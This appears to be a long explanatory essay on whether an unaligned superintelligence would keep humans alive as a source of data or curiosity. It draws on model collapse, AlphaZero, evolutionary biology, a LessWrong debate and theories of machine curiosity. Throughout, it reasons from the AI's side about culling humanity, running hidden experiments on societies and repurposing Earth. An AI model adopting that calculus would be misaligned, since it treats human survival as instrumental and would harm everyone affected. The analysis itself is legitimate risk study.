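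*Position* (2026), a paper on communities whose languages have little written text, argues that rare languages, dialects and viewpoints are especially vulnerable to model collapse. There may be too little existing data on them to prevent it. A superintelligence that wanted to learn a language with a few hundred speakers and no recordings would need those speakers, though not most other people, and only until it had recorded enough.

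### Learning without human examples

Instead of training on its own unchecked output, a model can learn from human examples or practise a task and find out whether it succeeded.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, started by learning from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. At each move, it searched through possible continuations to find a better choice than its first guess. It then adjusted its neural network to bring its first guesses closer to the search results and to predict the winner more accurately, and used the improved network to play the next games. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?*, David Silver, who led the work, uses the two systems as examples of how machines can surpass human ability without relying on human knowledge.

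AlphaZero got better by training on its own output, generation after generation. Unlike in model collapse, the rules of the game decided who won, so bad moves tended to lose and the losses corrected the network. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, nothing checked whether the text about jackrabbits was true or even relevant, so errors passed from one generation to the next.

Language models can learn in the same way wherever a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, traces the recent wave of this training to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that reinforcement learning with a simple reward signal is enough to teach complex reasoning. A model can even write its own exercises. It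 can write a program, run it to find the correct output, and then practise predicting the output of similar programs. The output gives the model new information even though the model wrote the program.

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a general case for this approach in 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They claimed that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" (quoted in VentureBeat). They argued that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so human data can't contain them. They also argued that agents would soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data as they became stronger. They proposed that agents instead act in the world and learn continually from what happens, which gives them harder and more informative experience as they improve.

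Both men have since founded companies on this idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first round, according to *Learning from experience* (2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake".

The training of commercial models has moved some way in this direction. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a large data supplier, involved reinforcement learning by February 2026. Six months earlier it was probably less than a quarter. But people still do much of the work. To teach a model to use banking websites, Scale's trainers have to build an imitation site that covers almost every step a customer might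 take. The skills models learn this way also transfer poorly to unfamiliar situations, and a Scale manager told Kantrowitz that there are "fundamental limitations". This helps explain why spending on human experts has risen along with reinforcement learning.

None of this shows that a superintelligence would need people to build its practice tasks. Trainers decide what a useful task looks like and how to score it. A superintelligence would already know what it wanted to achieve, and by definition it would be better than the trainers at designing exercises. Practice on websites that humans use would matter to it only if it still had to use those sites.

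### Is human life a scarce source of complexity?

An online essay defending the learning argument accepts that an AI can practise by itself but denies that this teaches it anything new. The essay treats learning as compression, in which an AI finds patterns that let it describe the world more briefly. On this view, simulation does the reverse, because the AI only unpacks patterns it already has. The essay therefore calls chess against itself "sterile" and argues that to become more intelligent, the AI must find patterns in something it did not generate.

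The essay then claims that such material is scarce. Most of the universe is empty, and stars and gas planets have little structure, so life on Earth and human civilisation are the richest known source. Almost any AI would want to be more intelligent because that would help it achieve its goals, and if it destroyed humanity it would destroy its own training data. Once it no longer had to fear people, it would leave them alone and interfere as little as possible, to avoid contaminating what it was studying.

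The first part of this argument is partly right. Information theory includes a result called the data processing inequality. If an AI builds a model M from observations of the world W, and then uses the model alone to generate simulated data Y, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The simulation can't reveal more about the world than the model already contained. This is why the invented heights never improved the estimate. The blogger who described people as a source of surprises in March 2026 relied on the same point.

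But the inequality covers only information about the world, and an AI can have information without having worked out what it implies. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so AlphaZero, which was given the rules, had all the information it needed before its first game. It still played badly at first, and it needed an enormous number of games to work out enough of what the rules implied to play better than any human. Working out such consequences can be as useful to an AI as learning new facts. A superintelligence would have far more computing power than AlphaZero but not an unlimited amount, so it could go on learning from mathematics, engineering and strategy for a very long time without observing anyone.

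A superintelligence would have to observe something to learn new facts, so the essay's claim about scarcity matters here. Complexity alone does not make data useful. A complete list of the positions of the air molecules in a room would be far longer than all the books in the world, but almost no decision would depend on it. The essay more sensibly focuses on patterns, and people do show more interesting patterns than air. But the patterns that matter most to a paperclip-making superintelligence are those of metals and energy, which it could study in experiments without people.

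The essay argues that the paperclip maker might one day meet a rival, such as an AI that makes screwdrivers, and that some pattern in human civilisation could help it win. A contest between two superintelligences is a bad example of a need for human data, because most of what the paperclip maker would need to know follows from physics and strategy. It could learn a lot of that by playing both sides in simulation, as AlphaZero did. Human history might still contain something useful about how rivals bargain or deceive each other, but the paperclip maker could get much of it from books, and the rest is unlikely to be decisive.

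The author can reply that even a tiny chance of a decisive advantage is worth a planet to an AI that has billions of them. This reply would be strong if the unknown pattern could only be on Earth, but the same reasoning also gives the AI a reason to preserve every volcano, comet and storm it finds. The argument works only if Earth is a much more likely source of the pattern than most other matter, and living people are a much more likely source than records of them. The first claim is plausible, but the essay doesn't show the second.

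Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that happy people living undisturbed are unlikely to be the arrangement of matter that would teach a superintelligence the most. It might learn more by forcing people to be creative, breeding a more obedient species, or building a machine to behave chaotically. The author replied that interference would contaminate the data, much as text from one language model contaminates the training of the next. This is a good answer if the AI wants to know how people behave without interference. But if it wants new patterns of any kind, contamination isn't a problem, because an engineered species would produce them too. The argument that an AI would leave humans in peace therefore depends on it wanting to know about humans in particular, not just valuing complexity in general.

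The essay's best example is the sterilisation of Mars probes, which space agencies carry out so that microbes from Earth don't spoil the search for life on Mars. The agencies do preserve something partly to learn from it. However, nobody yet has another use for Mars, and the rules protect possible evidence of life rather than the planet's complexity. If the search ended, much of the scientific reason for the rules would end too.

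### Which needs would remain?

Most of what people now supply to AI is knowledge about things other than themselves. A superintelligence could get that knowledge from existing records, its own experiments or reasoning. The rest is about people, but a superintelligence would need much of it only because people still existed.

| What people supply now | Would a superintelligence need living people for it? |
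|---|---|
| Facts about the physical world | No. It could read what people have written and measure the rest |
| Demonstrations of skilled work | No, once it does the work better than they do |
| Judgements of whether an answer is correct | No, wherever a proof, a program or an experiment can settle the matter |
| Judgements of what people like | Only while it wants to please, persuade or manage them |
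| News of what people are doing | Only while their actions affect its plans, or if it wants to study them |
| Evidence of how human minds work | Possibly, if it has a use for the knowledge and its records are incomplete |

The table leaves out the first few years, when experienced technicians could still be useful to the AI, and it assumes that the AI doesn't care about people. If its makers succeeded in giving it the goal of doing what people want, it would need to keep asking them, because their wishes change and new situations arise. But such an AI would already have a much better reason to keep people alive than wanting to learn from them.

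The remaining need is for evidence of how human minds work, and the calculation about heights suggests how far this need might go. If an AI had measured everyone's height, more measurements would tell it almost nothing about the species. Human behaviour is far more varied, and people do things in new circumstances that no record of their past would show. Living people could therefore supply new facts for much longer to an AI that wanted to predict them. An AI indifferent to human welfare would need another reason to want those predictions, and the most plausible is to learn about minds that evolution has produced elsewhere.

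## What could living people reveal about evolved minds that other evidence could not?

Humans are the only species we know of whose evolved minds can build machines, and eventually other minds. A superintelligence that studied them would also be studying its own origins, because people designed it and wrote much of what it learned from. It would probably have picked up human habits of thought from that writing, and could find and correct them more easily if it knew where they came from.

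### A sample of one

The existence of people shows that evolution can produce a technological mind, but very little about how often it does. Any AI built by a technological species will find one in its past, whether such species arise on one planet in ten or on only one planet in the galaxy.

Studying more people doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the AI wants to know how readily technological species keep their agreements, on average, and measures this in n people. Species differ from one another with variance τ², and people differ from one another with variance σ². If the AI uses the human average as its estimate for all technological species, its expected squared error is

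τ² + σ²/n

If both variances are 1, the error is 2 with one person, 1.01 with a hundred people and 1.000001 with a million. It never falls below 1, because everyone in the sample belongs to the same species. If the AI could instead measure one individual from each of a hundred technological species, the error would be 0.02.

This calculation assumes the AI could only take averages. It could also work out why people keep agreements, perhaps because their ancestors lived in small groups and repeatedly met the same partners, and then predict which other species would keep them too. To do this, it would have to know how much of a species' nature follows from its circumstances and how much comes from accidents along the way, which biologists have argued about for decades.

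### Does evolution repeat itself?

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the seas of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed from the Cambrian period, and letting it run again. The fossils there include animals with body plans unlike any alive today. According to *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* (2024), Gould argued that accidents such as unpredictable environmental catastrophes, rather than better body design, decided which lineages survived. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even if the tape ran a million times.

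His best-known opponent, Simon Conway Morris, compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean. He argued that life on Earth has a limited number of niches, each with a limited number of engineering solutions, so evolution keeps finding the same ones. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (2026), a study of fish that live in extreme environments, concludes that there is plenty of evidence for both views and that biologists should ask when evolution is predictable.

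The learning argument is strongest if the truth lies somewhere between Gould's view and Conway Morris's, so that some human traits would appear in almost any technological species, others are accidents, and the AI can't tell which are which without a lot of study. If Gould was right, people are irreplaceable because nothing like them will evolve again, but they are also a poor guide to minds elsewhere. If Conway Morris was right, people are a good guide, but other evolved minds would teach the AI much the same things.

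The evidence does suggest something in between. *Evolution*, a 2010 paper that defends predictability, notes that bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of single-celled life, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Bacteria and archaea that live in very hot or salty places also resemble each other, which might help scientists predict what microbes on other planets are like. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, surveyed the genetic changes behind visible differences among animals, plants and yeasts, and found that separate lineages had often evolved the same trait through mutations in the same genes. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (2026) adds many examples from plants. None of these cases involves a technological mind, though, and the fact that a swimming motor evolved twice is little evidence about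 whether language would evolve more than once.

*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains why chance matters most when the effect of one mutation depends on another. Some mutations help only if earlier ones are already present, so a lineage that missed the earlier ones can't benefit from the later ones. If every mutation had the same effect regardless of the rest of the genome, the order in which mutations arrived would make no lasting difference.

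Biologists call this historical contingency, a term that can mislead because it has two senses. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) distinguishes an event that is simply unlikely from one that depends on an earlier event but is quite likely once that event has happened. Human intelligence could be contingent in either sense. If it was unlikely at every step, the AI should expect to meet very few minds like ours. If it became likely once our ancestors had, say, free hands and large social groups, the AI could look for those conditions elsewhere.

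Orgogozo argues that imagining how evolution might have gone otherwise is difficult partly because it is hard to imagine organisms different from the ones we know. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this than we are, but it would still have to check what it imagined against evidence.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

*Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016) describes two ways of getting such evidence. Biologists can compare natural lineages that evolved separately in similar places, such as the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean islands, or grow microbes from a single ancestor in the laboratory and watch them evolve over many generations.

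The most famous laboratory example is an experiment that the microbiologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor and fed each the same small amount of the sugar glucose. The liquid they grow in also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Every day his laboratory moves one percent of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample from each flask. The frozen cells survive, so scientists can revive bacteria from earlier stages of the experiment.

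After about 15 years, or more than 30,000 generations, one population began to eat the citrate. Its descendants took over the flask and then diversified. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve populations to have begun eating citrate.

The mutation might have been very rare but able to occur in any flask at any time, or it might have been fairly ordinary but useful only in a cell that already had certain earlier mutations. In a test reported in 2008, Lenski and two colleagues thawed cells from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Trillions of cells from the original ancestor and from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate eaters. Cells from later samples produced them significantly more often, though still rarely. By about generation 20,000,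 the population had acquired something that made the change easier, more than 10,000 generations before anyone observed citrate eaters.

Leon and colleagues argue that the population also had to keep this potential until competition subsided. Early on, other helpful mutations were spreading quickly, and a bacterium that could use citrate only weakly would probably have lost to faster-growing rivals.

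A later extinction in the same flask shows how a single history can suggest the wrong cause. Some bacteria there never evolved the ability to eat citrate and lived on glucose and on carbon compounds that the citrate eaters released. The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, and then the glucose eaters died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that a better citrate eater had driven them to extinction. They thawed samples from before the extinction and reran that period many times, and the glucose eaters survived in every rerun. The glucose eaters could also re-establish themselves when the researchers returned them to the population that had lost them. The extinction was probably an accident, such as a brief disturbance in the flask.

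### The freezer and the flask

Lenski's experiment helps distinguish between what an AI could learn from preserved samples of people and what it could learn only by keeping a population going.

Researchers could rerun the evolution of the citrate-eating bacteria because they had frozen earlier generations. The living bacteria alone could not have shown which of their ancestors first had the potential to evolve this ability. Living people have the same limitation. To rerun the evolution of human intelligence, an AI would need the apes from which we descend, or at least their genomes, and none were preserved. It could reconstruct parts of those genomes by comparing DNA from many living people and from chimpanzees, but it would need only the DNA for this.

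If Lenski had frozen the original ancestor and stopped there, nobody would know that *E. coli* could evolve to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen, which took more than 30,000 generations. The best scientific reason to keep a living population of anything is probably that it can do things nobody thought to look for.

Learning from people this way would be slow. At 25 years per generation, 30,000 human generations would take 750,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed. That may not deter an AI that expects to last for billions of years, and cultures change much faster than genes. But only one of the twelve flasks of bacteria produced the surprise, and an AI that kept humanity as a single connected population would be running the experiment only once.

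Laboratories can freeze bacteria and later thaw them to continue the lineage, so there is little conflict between preserving samples and keeping lineages alive. Human embryos have also grown into healthy children after decades in storage, so an AI could preserve the species as frozen embryos if it had some way of gestating them. But a bacterium needs little more than its own cell and the right food, while a child needs people who already speak a language and know how to live together. Frozen embryos would preserve human biology but lose every existing society. That might not matter to an AI that only wanted to know what human bodies and brains are like at birth, but it would matter if the AI wanted to know what people do with those bodies and brains.

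### A quarrel on LessWrong

People who write about AI risk were arguing about this long before language models existed. In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, the Finnish AI writer Kaj Sotala asked for sources arguing that an AI would lose something essentially irreplaceable if it destroyed humanity. He excluded arguments about trade. He was preparing a survey of ideas about AI risk with Roman Yampolskiy. One commenter objected that an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler that he cited was "almost 150 years old", so the exchange dates from about 2012.

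One commenter replied that many superintelligences would study their origins intensely to learn what forms of alien life they might meet. He thought this applied even to an AI that only wanted to make as many gold atoms as possible. He expected the study to last for billions of years, because people are a rich source of evidence that would be hard to exhaust.

Another commenter asked why this would keep actual people alive for any significant time, since a single generation should produce more than enough data. The variance calculation supports this objection for facts about individuals, because a large sample soon leaves almost nothing to learn about the average person. The objection is weaker for anything that takes longer than a lifetime, just as watching Lenski's bacteria for one generation, a few hours, would have revealed nothing about how they evolved to use citrate.

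A third commenter agreed that an AI would have this motive but expected diminishing returns. As the AI put more resources into modelling aliens, the same amount of resources would yield fewer insights, and especially fewer that it could act on. How long the AI would have this reason to keep people depends on how fast the returns fall. Suppose that everything the AI can still learn from living people is worth 1,000 units to it, that keeping them uses up 1 unit, and that the value of what remains halves every century. After ten centuries, less than 1 unit is left to learn, and the AI no longer has this reason to keep them. If the value halves every hundred million years, that point comes after a billion years. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, though a superintelligence would presumably learn much faster than human scientists do.

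The commenter who expected billions of years of study also had to answer a list of rival sources. A critic told him that even an inexhaustible subject had to be the best use of the AI's resources, and suggested four alternatives:

| Rival source | Why it might be better | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' own history | The AIs exist anyway, and they could be far more varied than humans | Designers made these minds, so they are weak evidence about what evolution makes |
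| Other animals | They offer many species, and experiments on how intelligence evolves | No other animal has developed advanced technology |
| Purpose-made life forms | The AI can design them to test a particular hypothesis | They contain only what the AI thought to include |
| Simulated or newly raised humans | The AI can try many scenarios, where history offers only one | Simulations may be inaccurate, and raised humans are living humans |

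The critic did not write the right-hand column, but he could accept most of it and still be right that the sources together would be good enough. Other animals help with a weakness that studying more people cannot fix, which is that all people belong to one species with one evolutionary history. Crows, apes and octopuses all solve problems, and their last shared ancestor was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. An AI could learn from them which mental abilities tend to evolve repeatedly. It would learn much less about what happens after a species invents writing or machinery, because only humans have done so.

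The original commenter replied, roughly, that he expected AIs to preserve much of the ecosystem too, but that studying only non-human life would miss some of the most interesting parts of their own origins. He was mostly happy with experiments that created new humans, so his position was that some humans would exist, which is little comfort to anyone now alive. He conceded that human history would matter less once the AIs had met advanced aliens, since they would then have better evidence, but he thought such a meeting was unlikely soon.

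The finished survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), has no separate heading for the argument in its section on proposals to do nothing, where one might expect it. That section covers the views that AI is far off, that it poses little risk and that human extinction would not matter.

### How many people would a study need?

If an AI kept only some people for study, the number would depend on what it wanted to know. The number it would need to study human genes is easy to estimate.

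Everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. Take a gene variant that one chromosome in a thousand carries. The chance that a random chromosome lacks it is 0.999, so the chance that n unrelated people, with 2n chromosomes between them, all lack it is 0.999²ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them carries it is

1 − 0.999²ⁿ

This reaches 99% when n is about 2,300. At the 10 tons per person that Turchin assumed for space stations, a home for all of them would weigh about 23,000 tons, less than some large cruise ships. The number grows in proportion as the variant gets rarer:

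| Share of chromosomes with the variant | People needed for a 99% chance of including it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 23,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 2.3 million |

A sample of 2,300 people would contain four or five copies of a one-in-a-thousand variant on average. That is enough to show that the variant exists, but usually not what it does. To compare carriers with everyone else, or to see how rare variants work in combination, an AI would need many more people.

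A superintelligence could find a very wide range of genetic variants in the living population. Each child is born with roughly 60 one-letter changes in its DNA that neither parent had, so the eight billion people alive carry about 480 billion new changes between them. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each could change to one of three others, so there are nine billion possible one-letter changes. On average, each possible change has arisen afresh in about 50 living people, apart from the changes that no embryo survives. A laboratory could not easily produce a comparable catalogue of what small changes do to a human being. But the AI could read the genomes once and keep the files, and it could later make a particular change itself to see the effect.

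The genetic count leaves out almost everything that people learn from one another. There are about 7,000 living languages, so a group of 2,300 people could not include a native speaker of each, and studying conversation in a language requires at least two speakers. The group would also be too small to have stock markets, large cities, rival states or mass religions. If the AI wanted to understand technological civilisations, these might matter more to it than anything it could learn from individuals, since no one has built a spacecraft or a computer chip alone.

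When the AI studies large societies, its sample size is the number of societies, not the number of people. Suppose that one society in a thousand would develop in some unusual and important way. Even if the world's roughly 200 countries were independent, the chance of finding at least one such case among them would be only about 18%. They aren't independent, because they trade, fight and copy each other's laws. To have a 99% chance, the AI would need about 4,600 independent societies. If each needed a million people to have cities and industries of its own, the total would be 4.6 billion, more than half of everyone alive.

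The best argument from sampling for keeping humanity near its present size is that separate societies could show how technological species develop, but this would require a very different world. The AI would have to keep the societies apart, as Richard Lenski does with his flasks of bacteria. What this would be like for the people in them is a separate question. The AI would also have to stay hidden, because a society that knows it lives under a superintelligence is poor evidence of how technological species develop on their own. That development includes building a superintelligence. The people who built the AI can describe that step only while they are alive, and their descendants could repeat it only if the AI let them build another.

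## What would an AI built to be curious do with humans?

A paperclip maker, or an AI preparing to meet aliens, would study humans as a means to another goal. For an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake, K, the value to the AI of what living people could still teach it, would be above zero even if the knowledge never affected its other decisions. Whether K would be large enough for the AI to keep people alive depends on what exactly it found rewarding about learning.

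### Would a superintelligence be curious at all?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a very intelligent machine could find the facts it needs without being curious, contrary to a common assumption. It could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, which is the value-of-information calculation again, and investigate whenever the expected benefit exceeds the effort.

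One objection is that nobody can calculate the worth of a complete surprise, such as buried treasure found by idly poking at an odd patch of ground. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human instincts about which oddities deserve attention come from evolution, which kept the ones that tended to be useful. An AI could look at past cases in which idle investigation proved useful and adopt a policy based on them, such as always looking into strange squawking noises, and looking into discoloured ground when that takes little effort. It could also improve its policy much faster than evolution improves instincts. It wouldn't have to enjoy any of this, and it would have no reason to make itself enjoy it. People open car doors to get into cars, and a drug that made opening the doors delightful wouldn't make them drive any better.

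This shows that intelligence doesn't require curiosity, but a superintelligence could still have it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They also accept that an AI might develop lasting instincts about exploring if its early training rewarded exploration. But they think even an AI that started out curious might well replace that drive with a more efficient calculation.

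Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that such an AI would give up its curiosity is less convincing than the rest of their argument. They describe an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses to give itself the capacity for happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake would keep wanting them, because otherwise it would make fewer. It would give up its curiosity only if it wanted discoveries as a means to something else, or if curiosity got in the way of goals it cared about more. Yudkowsky and Soares partly grant this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't already prefer to investigate in an emotional way.

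Engineers also have a reason to build curiosity in. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recommends doing so from the start. He agrees that an ideal problem solver would discover the benefits of curiosity by itself, but an agent with limited computing power could waste a huge amount of it on discovering them, especially if it rarely got feedback from its environment. Researchers are still working on how to build the drive in. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, discusses how to define a reward that an agent earns for learning. A system that gets such a reward in training may not end up wanting knowledge, because training can produce other goals that happened to earn the same reward. But a curious superintelligence is possible, and some AI developers might build one deliberately.

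### The noisy television

A simple way to make a program curious is to reward it for errors in its own predictions, as Schmidhuber did in 1990. When such a program explores a maze, the corridors it has already visited become predictable and no longer produce a reward, so it moves on to new ones.

Now suppose someone puts a television showing static in the maze. Nobody can predict static, so every frame is a surprise and earns a reward. The agent may stay in front of the television forever. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

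Designers can avoid the problem by rewarding the agent for changes in its beliefs instead of for surprise. Suppose the agent finds a coin that is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If the coin is fair, an agent that seeks surprise will get about one bit of surprise from every toss, forever. An agent that seeks knowledge can learn only whether the coin is fair, which is one bit of information in total. It expects to learn about 0.15 bits from the first toss and less from later ones. After a few dozen tosses it is almost certain of the answer and has little reason to go on.

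The usual measure of such learning is information gain. If θ stands for whatever the agent doesn't know about how its world works, and Y for its next observation, then

information gain = uncertainty about θ before Y − expected uncertainty about θ after Y

An agent that already knows a signal is static gains no information from it. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, used a reward related to information gain in agents that played video games and controlled simulated bodies. Randomness is often a problem for curious agents, but the results suggest that this method copes well with it. The researchers measured changes in a compact summary of the agent's understanding rather than in its full model, which took far less computing power.

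An AI that sought surprise would prefer static to people, because static is far more surprising and the AI could produce as much of it as it liked with very few resources. This noisy TV problem undermines the popular argument that a superintelligence would find people interesting because they are unpredictable. The blogger who called humans a source of surprises in March 2026 relied partly on that argument. An AI that sought knowledge would care about human behaviour only to the extent that it could learn to predict it.

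### Interest as compression progress

Schmidhuber's theory is that an agent finds data interesting while it is learning to describe that data more briefly. He calls this compression progress. His example is Newton's law of gravity, which is short but makes it possible to describe the paths of a huge number of falling apples and other objects far more briefly than before. He describes a discovery as an unusually large improvement in compression.

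Let L(D, t) be the number of bits that the agent needs to describe some data D at time t. Its interest in the data is how fast this number falls:

I(D, t) = −dL(D, t) / dt

Schmidhuber expresses the same idea in terms of compression. He calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and defines the data's interest as the rate at which this beauty increases. In a computer program, the reward for each learning step is the number of bits it saves in describing the data.

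For example, suppose an agent watches screens made up of 1,000 squares, each black or white. It can always store a screen by writing down one bit for each square. The other figures here are rough:

| What the screen shows | Bits needed before study | Bits needed after study | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black squares | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Random static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The binary digits of π, which the agent hasn't recognised yet | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
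| The same digits of π, after the agent has recognised them | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Static contains the most information a screen can hold, by the ordinary definition of information, and the black screen contains almost none. The agent finds both boring because it can't learn to describe either more briefly. The digits of π look just like static to it at first, but they follow a rule. It finds them very interesting until it discovers the rule, and boring from then on.

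People probably fall somewhere in between. An AI could quickly learn a commuter's route to work, but which of two identical apples she picks up might always look random to it. It would be most interested in things like language, friendship and politics, which contain patterns that are hard to find. But according to Schmidhuber, an agent will also ignore a pattern if it takes more effort to find than patterns elsewhere. So the AI would have to learn more from people than from anything else it could study with the same effort. This is a version of the condition that K − S must exceed C.

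Schmidhuber also tells designers to have their agents record everything they observe: "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!" The agent earns rewards for finding shorter descriptions of this record. An AI that had filmed people for fifty years could therefore keep earning rewards by finding patterns in the films after everyone in them had died. It would miss whatever those people would have done next, but this would matter only if their behaviour contained patterns that weren't already in the films.

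### Schmidhuber's forecast

Schmidhuber believes that AIs with this sort of curiosity will be fascinated by people at first but will later lose interest. He predicted in Scientific American in 2017 that life would fascinate some AIs, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but that most would care more about what robots and software could do in space. He told The Hindu that year that in the long run they would be "much more interested in others of their kind". He repeated the prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he compared the AIs to a person who loses interest in things he understands.

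If interest is the speed at which an agent learns, as the theory behind this forecast holds, the AI's interest in people has to end when there is nothing left to learn about them. People might become less interesting than other subjects much earlier, once the AI had found the more obvious patterns in their behaviour. Schmidhuber expects trillions of different kinds of AI to compete in space and evolve quickly. If he is right, people would have to compete for the AI's attention with a growing supply of other things to study.

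In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he gave a reason for the AIs' loss of interest that doesn't involve compression. He argued that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can cooperate or compete with. Superintelligent AIs would therefore be interested in each other and "not so much in frogs and humans and ants". He didn't mention an early period of fascination there.

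Schmidhuber doesn't think people should fear this indifference, because humans are much more intelligent than ants and don't want to kill them all. But ants have done well because they are hardy and live almost everywhere, not because people protect them. He also acknowledged in The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, which is a more worrying precedent. He expects AIs to move into space, far from humans, but their solar collectors could still darken Earth, and the AIs would no longer be curious enough about humans to avoid it.

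### A machine that reveals its secret

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky objected that even a fascinated AI would have something better to do than watch people. A pseudo-random number generator is a short program that turns a small number, called a seed, into a very long stream of random-looking digits. An AI could build machines that emit such streams and reveal the seeds afterwards. Until it learned a seed, it would need to store the whole stream. Then it could replace the stream with the program and the seed, which take up far less space. If Anyone Builds It says that the AI could satisfy its drive thousands or millions of times more often this way than by talking to people.

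A rough calculation shows how badly people would do in this competition. Suppose each machine emits ten billion bits per second, which present-day computers can easily do, and then reveals a seed of 256 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory experience at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, eight billion people would together take in about 800 trillion bits per second, as much as 80,000 of the machines would emit. An AI that somehow recorded all this experience and compressed it to almost nothing would earn no more reward than it could get from the machines in one large building, and it could build billions of those machines.

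Schmidhuber might reply that the AI would get bored with the machines because it would soon know how they worked. But that knowledge wouldn't help it predict the next stream, because it wouldn't know the next seed. It would have to store the new stream in full until the machine revealed the seed, so each seed would save as much storage as the last. An agent with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed instead, but real agents can't, and Schmidhuber designed his theory for agents with limited computing power. The objection therefore succeeds against his rule as he wrote it.

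It doesn't work against every kind of curiosity. The AI saves ten billion bits when it learns a seed, but the seed contains only 256 bits of information, which determine the whole stream. If the AI were rewarded for learning new facts rather than for saving space, it would get at most 256 bits per machine, however long the machine ran, and nothing if it had chosen the seed itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that Schmidhuber noticed people could help an AI find simple explanations, but never asked how an AI that wanted only those explanations could get as many as possible. Their point applies to other rewards too. An AI that wanted new facts would look for the richest source of them, and people would still have to compete with everything else in the universe to be that source.

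### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau has studied theoretical agents whose only reward is knowledge. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every world a computer program could describe and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Even AIXI doesn't always explore enough to find the best way to act. According to the thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), negative results about AIXI partly motivated researchers to develop alternatives. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that doesn't need a teacher to reward it, because its goal is "simply" to explore its whole world.

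Orseau explained the advantage of this goal in a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent that wants rewards might take control of whatever delivers them, like laboratory rats that can stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. But he argued that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows anything it might put there. So a knowledge-seeking AI would learn nothing from a machine whose seed it had chosen.

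The 2011 agent worked only in worlds without chance. In other worlds, it might mistake noise for information and, as Orseau put it, "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a version that doesn't have this problem. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the laws of its world, each of which gives a probability for every observation. It is rewarded when its observations make it more certain which hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis it still takes seriously gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, then another toss changes none of its beliefs and earns nothing. So once it was sure that the coins were fair, it wouldn't gain from having the machines choose their seeds by tossing coins either.

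This agent is probably the closest thing in theory to the truth-seeking AI that Elon Musk hopes to build. Orseau and colleagues proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take and that it avoids inescapable traps, and both results bear on how it would treat people. A trap is a situation in which the agent would observe the same thing whatever it did, so it could predict everything perfectly but never learn anything more.

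Because it avoids traps, the agent won't cut itself off from knowledge for good. Destroying humanity wouldn't be a trap, because the agent could still explore the rest of the universe. It would compare what it could learn from living people with what it could learn by using their planet for something else, such as a larger telescope or particle accelerator. What it could learn from people would give it a reason to spare them, but it would have no rule against killing them.

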